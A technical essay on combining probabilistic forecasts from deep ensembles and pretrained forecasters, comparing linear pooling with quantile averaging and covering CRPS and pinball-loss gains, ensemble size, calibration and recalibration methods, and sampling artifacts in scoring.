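Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove the corresponding result for class probabilities. They also show that the gain does not depend on the outcome if the ensemble takes a geometric mean of the probabilities and rescales it to sum to one. Applied to the densities of the two example members, this method gives N(8.5,1), which improves on their average log score by 1.125 at every outcome. *Combining Predictors* describes an ensemble method, developed with Krogh, that builds on this version of the decomposition. *Diversity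 is the Strength of the AI Crowd* mistakenly treats the log-score gain from arithmetic averaging as a pure measure of disagreement, which is true only of the gain from geometric averaging.

The squared error of probabilities thus matches the linear pool, and the log score matches the geometric pool, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. Neyman and Roughgarden show in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) that, for a broad class of scores on questions with a finite number of answers, the matching rule gives the same gain whichever answer is correct, and no other rule guarantees a larger gain.

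No other combination can beat the average member's CRPS by more than D at every outcome. If one did, it would beat the linear pool at every outcome, and so also on average over outcomes drawn from the pool's own distribution. The CRPS is proper, so no forecast can beat the pool on that average. Other combinations can gain more than D at some outcomes, but only by gaining less at others.

### The average member and the best member

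D measures how much the pool improves on the members' average score. If the members differ only in their random seeds, that average is the expected score of a single run, so the pool beats a randomly chosen run on average. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) adds that the pool can never do worse than the worst run.

The pool beats its best member only when D exceeds the difference between the members' average CRPS and the best member's CRPS. In the example, this happens only for outcomes between about 7.9 and 9.1. At an outcome of 7, a forecaster who had known to use N(7,1) alone would have scored 0.234, compared with 0.863 for the pool.

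Over many days the comparison shifts in the pool's favour. One run may be ahead today and another tomorrow, so their leads partly cancel, while D is positive every day on which they disagree. If no run is better in the long run, the pool ends up ahead of all of them. If one member is consistently better, its lead remains. For two members, let w be the weight on the weaker one. The pool's average score is below the better member's when

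average score gap < (1 − w) × average of ∫ (F₁ − F₂)² dz.

With equal weights, the gap must be less than half the integral. Giving the weaker member less weight makes this condition easier to meet but reduces the gain.

In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) pooled temperature forecasts for UK sites from a physics-based model and an AI model. They gave 80% of the weight to whichever model scored better at each lead time. The physics-based model scored better for the first four days and the AI model on the fifth, but the pool beat both on all five. They chose the better model using the same winter months on which they scored the pool, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Pooling the AI model with a different physics-based model, whose forecasts were more similar to the AI model's,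 worked less well.

Krüger combined inflation forecasts from a survey and a statistical model with equal weights, and the gap between their scores was wider. For the current quarter, the survey had an energy score of 1.10 and the model 1.47. The pool scored 1.19, better than their average of 1.29 but worse than the survey. A year ahead, the model beat the survey, 1.67 to 1.83, and the pool scored 1.70. An equal-weight pool is useful here mainly to someone who does not know which forecast to trust at which horizon.

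A pool can also be less accurate than a forecast made without pooling. Choudhry and colleagues pooled forecasts that the pretrained model Chronos-2 made from altered histories. When they picked the alterations at random, the pooled point forecasts were 4.8% worse than the model's ordinary forecast. The pooled forecasts were 1.0% better than the ordinary one when they picked alterations that had worked on earlier parts of the series.

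More disagreement does not always improve the pool. Suppose the correct demand forecast is N(50, 2²) and two members both issue it. Shifting one up by 1 GW and the other down by 1 GW raises D from zero to 0.135 GW, but it also raises the members' average expected score by 0.140 GW, so the pool becomes slightly worse. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes more generally that extra diversity is sure to help only if the members' own quality stays fixed. Wood and colleagues saw this trade-off when they compared ensembles of small and larger networks on images of handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones were so much more accurate individually that their ensemble performed better.

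### The number of members

M equally weighted members form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair adds its integrated squared difference, divided by M², to D. Independent training runs of the same network are interchangeable, so every pair has the same expected difference, d̄. The expected gain over a single run is

M(M − 1)/2 × d̄/M² = (M − 1)/(2M) × d̄.

As M grows, this gain approaches d̄/2. A pool of M members achieves a fraction 1 − 1/M of that limit, so two members give half of it, five give 80% and ten give 90%. If d̄ is 0.140 GW, as for the two demand forecasts, the limit is 0.070 GW, and the gains from two, five and ten members are 0.035, 0.056 and 0.063 GW.

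The same result describes what happens to training noise. Let F_∞ be the average of the distributions from all possible training runs. The expected CRPS of a pool of M members is

CRPS(F_∞, y) + d̄/(2M).

The first term contains the shared error and does not change with M. The second term is the CRPS added by training noise, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

Two trained networks are enough to estimate roughly how much an unlimited ensemble would improve on a single run. The estimate is twice the average of D over many forecast dates. It doesn't require observed outcomes, so it works on dates for which the true demand is still unknown. However, it depends on one pair of runs, and a third run would supply two more pairs to check it against.

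Mattei and Garreau conclude more generally that, under any convex score, adding another interchangeable member never makes the expected score worse, though they do not compute the gain. The expectation is an average over possible training runs, so a sixth network can still hurt a particular ensemble of five. The guarantee does not hold for scores that are not convex, such as classification accuracy. In their test on images of skin lesions, the log score improved steadily as the ensemble grew, while the accuracy followed no clear pattern.

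Their counterexample for members that are not interchangeable could easily occur by accident. If someone trains two networks independently and then adds a copy of the first as a third member, perhaps by reusing a random seed, the copied network gets two thirds of the weight. The expected gain falls from 0.25 d̄ to 0.22 d̄, so the three-member ensemble has a worse expected CRPS than the original pair.

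## Why averaging quantiles lowers the pinball loss

The linear pool lowers the CRPS by an amount that does not depend on the outcome, but at a single quantile level it can score worse than the average member. Quantile averaging never has a higher pinball loss than the members' average, whatever the level or outcome, but the gain depends on where the outcome falls and is often zero at any one level.

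### A single quantile level

The pinball loss of a quantile q at level τ is the larger of two linear expressions:

L(q, y) = max{τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y)}.

Let q̄ = Σ w_m q_m be the weighted average of the members' quantiles, with positive weights that sum to one. Then τ(y − q̄) is the weighted average of the values τ(y − q_m). Each of these values is at most that member's loss, so τ(y − q̄) is at most the members' weighted average loss. By the same argument, the same bound holds for (1 − τ)(q̄ − y). The loss of q̄ is one of these two numbers, so it cannot exceed the weighted average loss.

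Plotted against q, the pinball loss forms two straight lines that meet at the outcome. If all the members' quantiles are on the same side of the outcome, their losses lie on the same line, so the averaged quantile's loss equals the average of the members' losses. For example, the two demand forecasts with means of 50 and 51 GW have 0.9 quantiles of 52.6 and 53.6 GW. If demand is 54 GW, their losses are 1.26 and 0.36, which average 0.81. The averaged quantile, 53.1 GW, also has a loss of 0.81.

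If demand is 53 GW, it falls between the two quantiles. Their losses are now 0.36 and 0.06, which average 0.21, while the averaged quantile's loss is 0.01.

The exact gain is easy to derive. Let A be the members' average shortfall below the outcome, counting zero for any member whose quantile is above it, and let B be their average overshoot, counted in the same way. The average loss is τA + (1 − τ)B, and the averaged quantile is off by the difference between A and B. If A is larger, its loss is τ(A − B), and subtracting this from the average loss leaves B. If B is larger, its loss is (1 − τ)(B − A), and the subtraction leaves A. So

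gain = min(A, B).

The gain does not depend on the level τ. For two equally weighted members with q₁ < y < q₂, A is (y − q₁)/2 and B is (q₂ − y)/2, so the gain is half the distance from the outcome to the nearer quantile. In the example, the nearer quantile is 0.4 GW away and the gain is 0.20. The gain is largest when the outcome is exactly halfway between the quantiles, where it equals a quarter of the gap between them.

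### Bracketing

Forecasters call it bracketing when the outcome falls between the members' quantiles at the same level. The term comes from Larrick and Soll's *Intuitions about combining opinions* (2006), which is about how people underrate averaging.

*Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (Nitka and Weron, 2023) gives an example from the German market. For an hour in which the price was 31.89 euros, a neural network's median was off by 0.52 euros and a statistical model's by 1.24 euros. The average of the two medians was off by only 0.36 euros, so they must have been on opposite sides of the price. At the median, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so averaging the medians reduced the loss from 0.44, the mean for the two models, to 0.18. The gain of 0.26 is half the distance from the price to the nearer median.

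Grushka-Cockayne, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2017), in *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs*, argue that under a good quantile score, a group's combined quantile should beat that of a randomly chosen member only when the members bracket the outcome. They work out which proper scores have this property when the quantiles are combined with a generalised average, such as the ordinary mean. The score has to match the average. For example, if the pinball loss is computed on the logarithm of demand, the matching combination is the geometric mean of the quantiles. Using the ordinary mean instead can produce gains or losses without any bracketing.

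### From one level to the CRPS

The CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels, so the CRPS gain is

2 ∫ min(A(τ), B(τ)) dτ.

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* proves that the gain from averaging quantiles can't be negative for any set of weights. With two equally weighted members, the gain is the distance from the outcome to the nearer quantile, integrated over the levels at which the outcome lies between the two members' quantiles.

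Averaging the quantiles of the members N(7,1) and N(10,1) gives N(8.5,1). The table compares the gains of quantile averaging and the linear pool over the average member (gains computed before rounding).

| Outcome | Levels with bracketing | Average member's CRPS | CRPS of quantile averaging | Gain from quantile averaging | Gain from linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 1.335 | 0.994 | 0.341 | 0.472 |
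| 8.5 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.994 | 0.234 | 0.761 | 0.472 |
| 12 | above 0.98 | 2.944 | 2.936 | 0.008 | 0.472 |

Quantile averaging gains more than the pool for outcomes between about 7.3 and 9.7, and less everywhere else. When the outcome is 12, both members' quantiles are too low at nearly every level, so averaging them gains almost nothing. The pool still gains 0.472 because it is wider.

Averaging quantiles therefore makes sense if you think the truth lies between the members, and pooling makes sense if you think one member is right but don't know which. If outcomes follow N(8.5,1), quantile averaging has the lower expected CRPS by 0.109, and if they follow the equal mixture of the two members, the pool's is lower by the same amount. This symmetry holds for any pair of forecasts, because the expected CRPS penalty for issuing F when G is true is the integral of (F − G)², which does not change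 when F and G are swapped.

The bet is much smaller for two training runs of the same network. For the two demand forecasts, the corresponding difference is only 0.0003 GW, compared with a gain of about 0.035 GW from either kind of averaging. When two members have the same shape and their centres are a small distance δ apart, the CRPS gain from quantile averaging is approximately

(δ²/4) × f(y),

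where f(y) is the density of the averaged forecast at the outcome. For the demand forecasts, this is about 0.050 GW if demand is 50.5 GW and 0.004 GW if it is 55 GW. If outcomes follow the averaged forecast, the gain averages out to approximately the pool's constant gain, D. If outcomes land in the tails more often than the forecast implies, quantile averaging gains less than D, and if they land near the centre more often, it gains more.

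### Gains at different quantile levels

At extreme levels the outcome rarely falls between the members' quantiles, which tends to keep the absolute gain from averaging small. The expected pinball loss is also small at those levels, so the percentage gain need not be small.

The expected loss has slope F(q) − τ, where F is the true distribution, so near the true quantile it curves upwards like a squared error. Its curvature is the density of outcomes at that point. If the members' quantiles are close together, the expected gain from averaging them is therefore about

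½ × (density of outcomes at the quantile) × (variance of the members' quantiles).

So although the gain at a given level is zero on most days, the total over many days is predictable. The variance of the members' quantiles determines the gain, so, as with the linear pool, M interchangeable members achieve approximately a fraction 1 − 1/M of the gain that an unlimited number would.

Suppose demand follows N(50.5, 2²), the average of the two demand forecasts. The results at three levels are:

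| Level | Chance of bracketing | Expected gain (GW) | Gain as a share of the members' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.025 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.011 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 1.4% | 0.002 | 3% |

The percentage is the same at each level because, for a correct normal forecast, the expected loss and the density of outcomes are both proportional to the standard normal density at that quantile. But at the 0.99 level, the whole gain comes from about five evenings a year, so it could easily fail to appear in a test period of a few months.

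When members differ mainly in width rather than mean, averaging helps mostly in the tails. If two members have the same mean but standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.2 GW, averaging their quantiles leaves the pinball loss unchanged at the median but lowers it by about 0.8% at the 0.9 level and 2.7% at 0.99.

Published results for individual quantile levels usually compare one combination with another, so they do not show the gain over the average member. Yu and colleagues compared quantile averaging with the linear pool at 23 levels, using weekly forecasts of Covid deaths for the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and the whole US. On average over these 52 locations, the pool was more accurate at levels from 0.4 to 0.8, while quantile averaging was much more accurate in the upper tail. The pattern varied by location. In the first half of the data, the pool was better in the lower tail and quantile averaging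 in the upper tail for New Hampshire, and the reverse was true for Kentucky. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, which used a test period that started earlier, reports that quantile averaging was worse than the pool at most levels and better only at the extreme upper ones.

Nitka and Weron compared quantile averages of electricity price forecasts using equal weights with those using weights fitted separately at each percentile. The ensembles differed most below the median and were nearly equal above it, and their ranking changed at the three lowest percentiles. An ensemble's CRPS can therefore hide weaknesses at the quantiles a user cares about, such as the low ones a battery owner might use to set a buying price.

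### When quantile averaging scores better than the pool

The main theoretical comparison of the two methods is by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*. The equal means and the smaller variance of quantile averaging are their results. The difference in variance can be calculated exactly. The pool's expected square is the average over members of ∫ Q_m(τ)² dτ, while for quantile averaging it is the integral of the squared average quantile. Since the means are equal,

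variance of pool − variance of quantile average = ∫ (variance of the members' quantiles at level τ) dτ.

The quantiles of N(7,1) and N(10,1) are 3 apart at every level, so the variance between the two members' quantiles is always 2.25. This fully explains why the pool has a variance of 3.25 while the quantile average has a variance of 1.

Lower variance does not guarantee that every interval is narrower. Lichtendahl and colleagues prove that any interval containing the median is at least as narrow under quantile averaging as under the pool when the members share a scale and a symmetric, single-peaked shape, and their means are spread symmetrically around the average.

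Narrowing the forecast helps only if the pool is too wide. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* gives a rule for members with the same symmetric shape and scale, which is to use quantile averaging if both combinations had too much variance in past forecasts and the pool if both had too little. But variance is not the only factor. When Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, quantile averaging scored better when the pool was underconfident, as expected, but also when it was overconfident, which they say can happen because of the shape of the averaged forecast.

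Krüger simulated a case that should favour quantile averaging. The outcome was the sum of three signals plus noise. Each of three forecasters saw one signal and issued the correct distribution given that signal. When the signals were equally informative, quantile averaging had a mean CRPS of 0.95, the pool 0.96 and a single forecaster 1.05. A forecaster who saw all three signals would have scored 0.68, so neither way of averaging came close to using all the information. When one forecaster was about 30% more accurate than the others, quantile averaging scored 1.08 and the pool 1.09, both worse than the best forecaster's 1.01. In this simulation, the forecasters' accuracy affected the score far more than the choice of averaging method did.

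Schulz and Lerch found a larger difference for deep ensembles on simulated data with normally distributed noise. Averaging the quantiles of networks that output normal distributions closed up to 12.5% of the gap between the average network and the best possible forecast, while the pool closed at most 2.5%. Some of this difference could arise because they scored the pool from 1,000 random draws. This raises its expected CRPS by about 0.1%, a noticeable share of the gap if the networks are already within about 1% of the optimum. In a second simulation, the noise was skewed, so no normal distribution could fit it, and the pool did better for the same type of network.

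Results outside deep ensembles are just as mixed. Among the studies that *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* reviews, two on electricity prices favour the pool and one favours quantile averaging, while a study of wave heights finds little difference. On large collections of expert judgements, the pool was clearly more accurate. Experts often give distributions that are too narrow, which would explain why the pool's extra width helps there.

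### Combinations between the two

Angular combining is a compromise with one adjustable parameter, c. It can be carried out in three steps.

1. Add c × τ to each member's quantile function, which widens every member by the same amount.
2. Combine the widened members with the linear pool.
3. Subtract c × τ from the quantile function of the result.

Setting c to zero gives the ordinary pool. As c grows, the result approaches quantile averaging, because the widening makes the differences between members small relative to each member's spread, and pooling then nearly agrees with quantile averaging. On a plot of the distribution functions, c sets the slope of the lines along which the method averages. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* proves that the result has the same mean as the pool and a lower variance, and that its CRPS never exceeds the members' average CRPS.

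To vary the slope across the distribution, Yu and colleagues average along lines that fan out from one to three fixed points. They call this radial averaging, and choose the points by trying a grid of positions and keeping the one with the lowest pinball loss on past forecasts. Their results on the second half of the Covid data, relative to the linear pool, were:

| Method | US total | Average over all 52 series |
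|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 12.5% better | 4.5% worse |
| Angular averaging | 9.3% better | 2.2% better |
| Radial averaging | 11.1% better | 4.0% better |

The hybrids were safer choices than quantile averaging, though quantile averaging remained the best method for the national total. Radial averaging did badly in a few states. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a forecaster who occasionally submitted extreme values, and they suggest removing such outliers before averaging.

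The members in this test were models from different teams, often more than 30 at a time, and their forecasts could be far apart. For training runs whose forecasts are as close as the two demand forecasts, fitting a slope between the two methods would hardly change the published quantiles.

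## What averaging does to calibration and sharpness

Combining the forecasts of a deep ensemble, whether by linear pool or by quantile averaging, does not produce a sharper forecast than the average member does. The effect on calibration depends on how wide the members' forecasts are. If they are too narrow, averaging can correct the overconfidence, but if they are already calibrated, the combined forecast is underconfident.

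### Sharpness

A forecast's implied CRPS is the average score it would get if outcomes followed the forecast distribution. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this is 0.564σ. It can be computed without observed outcomes, and Krüger uses it to measure how much uncertainty a forecast expresses.

The linear pool's implied CRPS is the members' average plus their disagreement, D, so the pool is less sharp than its average member whenever the members differ. Under quantile averaging, the implied CRPS equals the members' average, because it is given by ∫ τ(1 − τ) dQ(τ), which is linear in the quantile function Q. Likewise, the quantile-averaged 80% interval is as wide as the members' 80% intervals are on average.

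### Auto-calibrated and realistic forecasts

Krüger's results use two definitions of calibration. A forecast is auto-calibrated if, whenever it predicts a distribution F, the outcomes on those occasions follow F. For example, on the evenings when a network forecasts N(50, 2²), demand should have a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 2 GW.

A forecast is realistic if its average CRPS equals its average implied CRPS. It is underconfident if its average CRPS is lower than the implied average, and overconfident if it is higher. Every auto-calibrated forecast is realistic, but not every realistic forecast is auto-calibrated. For example, a forecast that is always 1 GW too high can be realistic if it is wide enough to allow for the bias.

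### Why a pool of calibrated members is underconfident

Suppose an ensemble's two members forecast whether demand will exceed 52 GW, which depends on the weather and a factory's schedule. Each factor is equally likely to favour high or low demand, independently of the other. The probability of exceeding 52 GW is 0.9 if both favour high demand, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if neither does. One member uses only the weather and the other only the schedule, so each correctly forecasts 0.7 when its factor favours high demand and 0.3 when it favours low demand.

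When both members forecast a 0.7 probability that demand will exceed 52 GW, the pool also forecasts 0.7, but demand exceeds that level on 90% of those evenings. When both forecast 0.3, demand exceeds that level on only 10%. The pool's probabilities are too close to 0.5, even though each member is perfectly calibrated.

The pool still scores better than its members. Its mean squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.21 for each member and 0.17 for a forecaster who knows both facts. If the pool's probabilities were correct, its expected squared error would be the average of p(1 − p) over its forecasts p, which is 0.23. Its actual error is 0.04 lower, exactly twice the members' average disagreement of 0.02.

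Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that linear combinations of calibrated event probabilities are underconfident. In 2013 they extended the result to whole distributions, as Schulz and Lerch recount. Krüger shows that if all members are realistic, pooling raises the implied CRPS by the members' disagreement, D, and lowers the actual CRPS by the same amount. The pool is therefore underconfident by exactly 2E[D], where E[D] is the average of D over many forecasts.

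The gain in score and the underconfidence therefore grow together. If the members are equally accurate and every pair differs by the same amount, equal weights maximise E[D] and so give the pool both its best score and its greatest underconfidence.

### Quantile averaging is underconfident too

Quantile averaging does not change the implied CRPS, but it lowers the actual CRPS whenever the members bracket the outcome. Krüger concludes that a quantile average of realistic members is underconfident if the members sometimes bracket the outcome over some range of quantile levels. The quantile average also cannot be auto-calibrated, even if every member is. When the members are close together, the gain from quantile averaging is roughly D, so the quantile average is about half as underconfident as the pool.

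Krüger illustrates this with the simulation of three forecasters who each see one signal. On average, a forecast's variance should equal the squared error of its mean. When the signals are equally informative, the mean squared error of the combined forecast is 2.83, while the average variance is 4.17 for the pool and 3.5 for the quantile average. Both forecasts are too wide, and the pool's excess variance is twice as large.

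### Networks that differ only in their seeds

Krüger's forecasters have different information. The members of a deep ensemble usually learn from the same data, but training noise has the same effect as different information. Suppose the error in each network's mean has a variance of 4, of which 0.5 is training noise and 3.5 is error that all the networks share. Two networks' means would then typically differ by about 1 GW, as in the earlier demand example.

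A single network must forecast a variance of 4 to be calibrated, which includes the variance from its own training noise. Averaging many networks removes this noise from the mean, so the error variance falls to 3.5. Quantile averaging keeps the members' variance of 4, which still includes the removed noise. The pool adds the variance of the members' means, for a total of 4.5.

For a very large ensemble with normal errors, the results are:

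| Forecast | Variance | Coverage of 90% interval | Implied CRPS (GW) | Actual CRPS (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4.0 | 90% | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| Quantile averaging | 4.0 | 92% | 1.128 | 1.057 |
| Linear pool | 4.5 | 94% | 1.197 | 1.060 |
| Averaged mean with the correct width | 3.5 | 90% | 1.056 | 1.056 |

The single network is the only one of the first three that is calibrated, and it has the worst score. The CRPS depends on the accuracy of both the centre and the width, and here the centre matters far more. Averaging improves the score by about 0.07 GW, while then correcting the width would gain only 0.001 GW for quantile averaging and 0.004 GW for the pool. A user who cares only about the CRPS could ignore the miscalibration. It matters more to someone who holds reserves to cover the 0.95 quantile, because a quantile that is too high means paying for reserves that are rarely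 needed.

Real networks may be miscalibrated even before averaging. A network that overfits has smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so it can learn to forecast distributions that are too narrow. The next table keeps the same errors but changes the variance each member forecasts.

| Members' variance | Members | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | underconfident | more underconfident | most underconfident |
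| 4.0 | calibrated | underconfident | more underconfident |
| 3.5 | overconfident | calibrated | underconfident |
| 3.0 | more overconfident | overconfident | calibrated |

In a large ensemble, quantile averaging gives the right width if the members' widths do not account for training noise. The pool gives the right width if the members' variance is too small by twice the variance of the training noise.

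### Evidence from trained networks

Schulz and Lerch examined the PIT histograms of several ensembles. None of these ensembles forecast a time series, but the results match the table. One ensemble used Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights from a fitted distribution, on 8,192 records of a simulated robot arm. The members that output a normal distribution or a histogram were overconfident. Quantile averaging combined them into calibrated forecasts, while the pool produced underconfident ones.

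A second ensemble predicted house prices from a dataset of only 506 cases, with each network trained on a different random resample. The members with normal or Bernstein polynomial output were strongly overconfident. Pooling them produced calibrated forecasts, while quantile averaging corrected only a little of the overconfidence. The members with histogram output were underconfident on the same data, and both methods produced forecasts that were even more underconfident.

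Krüger's exchange-rate forecasts show that pools can also be underconfident outside neural networks. Each of the ten members used a window of past daily observations as its forecast distribution, with window lengths from 250 to 2,500 observations. The equal-weight pool was clearly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not for the euro or the yen. Pools of inflation forecasts showed no significant miscalibration. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only if the members are realistic.

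### How well calibrated pretrained forecasters are

Deep networks that classify images are often overconfident, which would favour the linear pool. Pretrained forecasters do not seem to share this bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong on six datasets, including retail sales, blood glucose and crime reports. It compared the stated level of each quantile with the share of outcomes below it. The average difference was mostly close to or below 5 percentage points, and the models were not systematically overconfident or underconfident. Two baselines fitted to each dataset, the neural network N-BEATS and the statistical model ARIMA, were consistently underconfident.

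Adler and colleagues suggest that training on the quantile loss explains the difference from image models. There were exceptions:

- On monthly patent counts, every model was overconfident, including the baselines.
- Models that forecast far ahead by feeding their own forecasts back in were overconfident, especially when they produced only a few steps at a time.
- When the researchers replaced the models' quantile outputs with a normal distribution, the forecasts became underconfident.

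*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, however, reports widespread miscalibration across 14 models and 55 dataset configurations, with the degree varying between models. Pooled over all forecast horizons, observed frequencies differed from the stated levels by an average of about 5 percentage points for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt but 15 for Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Even a generally good model can be poorly calibrated on a particular series. Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle contained 77% of outcomes.

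Neither study measured the calibration of ensembles. Their results suggest quantile averaging as the default for pretrained models, since it widens the forecast less than the linear pool does and needs only the quantiles that most of these models output. The linear pool is worth trying if past forecasts were clearly overconfident. Fine-tuning could change a model's calibration, and Adler and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, so anyone averaging several fine-tuned copies should check their calibration rather than rely on results for the original model.

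### Recalibrating before or after combining

Calibrating each network before combining them necessarily makes the pool underconfident. Schulz and Lerch cite two earlier studies of deep ensembles, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) and Wu and Gales (2021), which found that pooled predictions were miscalibrated and needed recalibration after pooling.

For quantile averaging, shifting and scaling every member by the same amounts gives the same result as shifting and scaling their average. But the amounts themselves depend on whether they are fitted to the errors of single networks or to the errors of the average. In the example above, fitting to single networks would give a target variance of 4, while fitting to the average would give 3.5.

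The fit also needs data that the networks did not train on, because errors on training data are usually smaller than errors on new data. It should be done after the ensemble size is final, because the width of the pool and the error of its mean both depend on the number of members.

### Fitting an intercept and a common weight

Schulz and Lerch propose correcting averaged quantiles with two numbers, an intercept a and a weight w that is the same for all members:

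Q(τ) = a + w Σ Q_m(τ).

1. Train the networks and then leave them unchanged.
2. For each case in a validation set, add up the members' quantiles at each level.
3. Find the a and w that give the lowest average CRPS on the validation set.
4. Use the same a and w for every new forecast.

With M members, a = 0 and w = 1/M give ordinary quantile averaging. A larger w widens the forecast and a smaller one narrows it. The fit took around 30 seconds with about 1,500 validation cases, a negligible time compared with training the networks.

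The weight also multiplies the centre of the forecast, which limits this method when demand varies a lot. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 1.87 GW requires multiplying the averaged quantiles by 0.935. An intercept of 3.2 GW then keeps a median of 50 GW in place, but the same two numbers turn a median of 40 into 40.6 and a median of 60 into 59.4. On those days, the shift would cost about 0.06 GW in CRPS, far more than the 0.001 GW gained from the correct width. The fit would therefore leave the width almost unchanged. Scaling only the distances from the averaged median avoids this:

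Q(τ) = a + Q̄(0.5) + c · (Q̄(τ) − Q̄(0.5)),

where Q̄ is the ordinary quantile average and c is the fitted scale.

A small validation set can also lead to a poor fit. On the house-price data, with about 91 validation cases, the fitted intercept and weight narrowed the intervals even though the normal and Bernstein forecasts were overconfident after quantile averaging.

### The beta-transformed pool

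Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy for the linear pool is to pass its probabilities through the distribution function B of a beta distribution, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto itself:

F(z) = B(F_LP(z)).

1. Compute the pool for each validation case.
2. Choose the beta distribution's two parameters, α and β, to give the best average score on those cases.
3. For a new forecast, publish as the τ quantile the pool's quantile at level B⁻¹(τ).

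If both parameters are 1, the forecast doesn't change. Equal values above 1 narrow it, equal values below 1 widen it, and unequal values also shift it. For the large pool in the example, with a forecast variance of 4.5 and an error variance of 3.5, both parameters should be about 1.23. The published 0.9 quantile is then the pool's 0.87 quantile.

The third step relabels the pool's quantiles, as other recalibration methods do with different maps. Isotonic recalibration counts how often past outcomes fell below each quantile and uses that frequency as the new label. If 87% of outcomes fell below the 0.9 quantile, it becomes the 0.87 quantile. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested this on single pretrained models. Fitting the map on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled calibration error on later ones by 37% on average. When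 the fitting cases came from random dates, the reduction was 67%, probably because those cases resembled the test period more closely.

An isotonic map fitted only to quantile levels 0.1 to 0.9 is flat outside that range, so it did not improve the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, more than halved the error in the tails.

### Conformal adjustment

Conformal methods adjust an interval until it has the desired coverage. The basic version for a 90% interval works as follows.

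1. On n held-out evenings, measure how far the outcome fell outside the averaged interval. If it fell inside, use minus the distance to the nearer end.
2. Sort these n numbers and take the one with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 evenings, this is the 90th smallest.
3. Move both ends of the next interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

The new interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome if the held-out evenings and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds even if the original forecast is poor, though the interval will then need to be wide. The method targets coverage rather than the CRPS. It also corrects one interval at a time, so a full set of quantiles needs several adjustments and a check that they don't cross.

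Demand records are rarely exchangeable, because seasons and habits change. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists methods that update the adjustment over time or recentre the interval using recent errors. According to the survey, researchers developed these methods for other kinds of forecasters and have not evaluated them on pretrained ones. But pretrained models can forecast a new series without training on it, which leaves more of its history for the adjustment.

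### Faults that remain

All three repairs, as described, apply one correction to every forecast, so they cannot remove errors that cancel on average. Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle are an extreme case. Their calibration error was less than 1 percentage point with all horizons pooled, but at particular times of day the share of outcomes below a quantile was off by up to 38 points. Isotonic recalibration raised the average error at individual horizons from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

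*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves a limit for any method that relabels quantiles in the same way at every horizon. After relabelling, the average calibration error at individual horizons is at least half the amount by which it originally exceeded the pooled error. Raising a quantile's level raises its coverage at every horizon, which helps where coverage was too low and hurts where it was too high. Fitting a separate correction for each hour avoids this problem but leaves less data for each fit.

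Errors can also depend on how high or low the forecast is. When Moirai-Small predicted high pollution, about 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, compared with about 2% when it predicted low pollution. The forecasts were too extreme in both directions, and relabelling barely changed this. The intercept and weight might help somewhat, since a smaller weight pulls high forecasts down and low ones up, but it also narrows all of them.

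An intercept and a weight also cannot change the shape of a distribution. On the robot-arm data, the Bernstein networks had a wave-shaped PIT histogram, which stayed wave-shaped after quantile averaging, with or without fitted parameters. Relabelling could flatten the histogram, but no recalibration removes the error that the members share. Recalibration can make the intervals wide enough on average, but it cannot identify the evenings when every member will miss a cold snap.

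## How large the measured gains are and how many members they take

An ensemble can appear to beat its members by almost 1% even when all the members issue the same forecast. This happens with networks like DeepAR, which produce forecasts as samples, because a larger ensemble has more samples. Since the real gains from averaging training runs can be as small as 1 or 2%, any comparison has to exclude this effect.

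### A false gain from extra samples

The usual sample estimate of the CRPS treats the S draws x₁ to x_S as if they were the whole forecast distribution:

CRPS = (1/S) Σ |x_k − y| − (1/(2S²)) Σ Σ |x_k − x_l|.

The double sum covers all S² pairs of draws, including S pairs that match a draw with itself. Those pairs have a distance of zero, so the average distance is too small by a fraction 1/S, and the score is too high by E|X − X'|/(2S) on average. For a correct normal forecast, this excess is 1% of the CRPS with 100 draws and 10% with 10 draws.

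Suppose an operator trains five networks that turn out to be identical and takes 100 draws from each. A single network's score is 1% too high, and the pooled score, based on 500 draws, is 0.2% too high, so the pool looks 0.8% better. With 10 draws per network, the pool would look 7% better.

Converting each network's samples to quantiles and averaging those across the five identical networks would still produce about the same false gain. Sampling noise in each quantile raises its expected pinball loss, and integrating the increase over all levels again gives approximately E|X − X'|/(2S).

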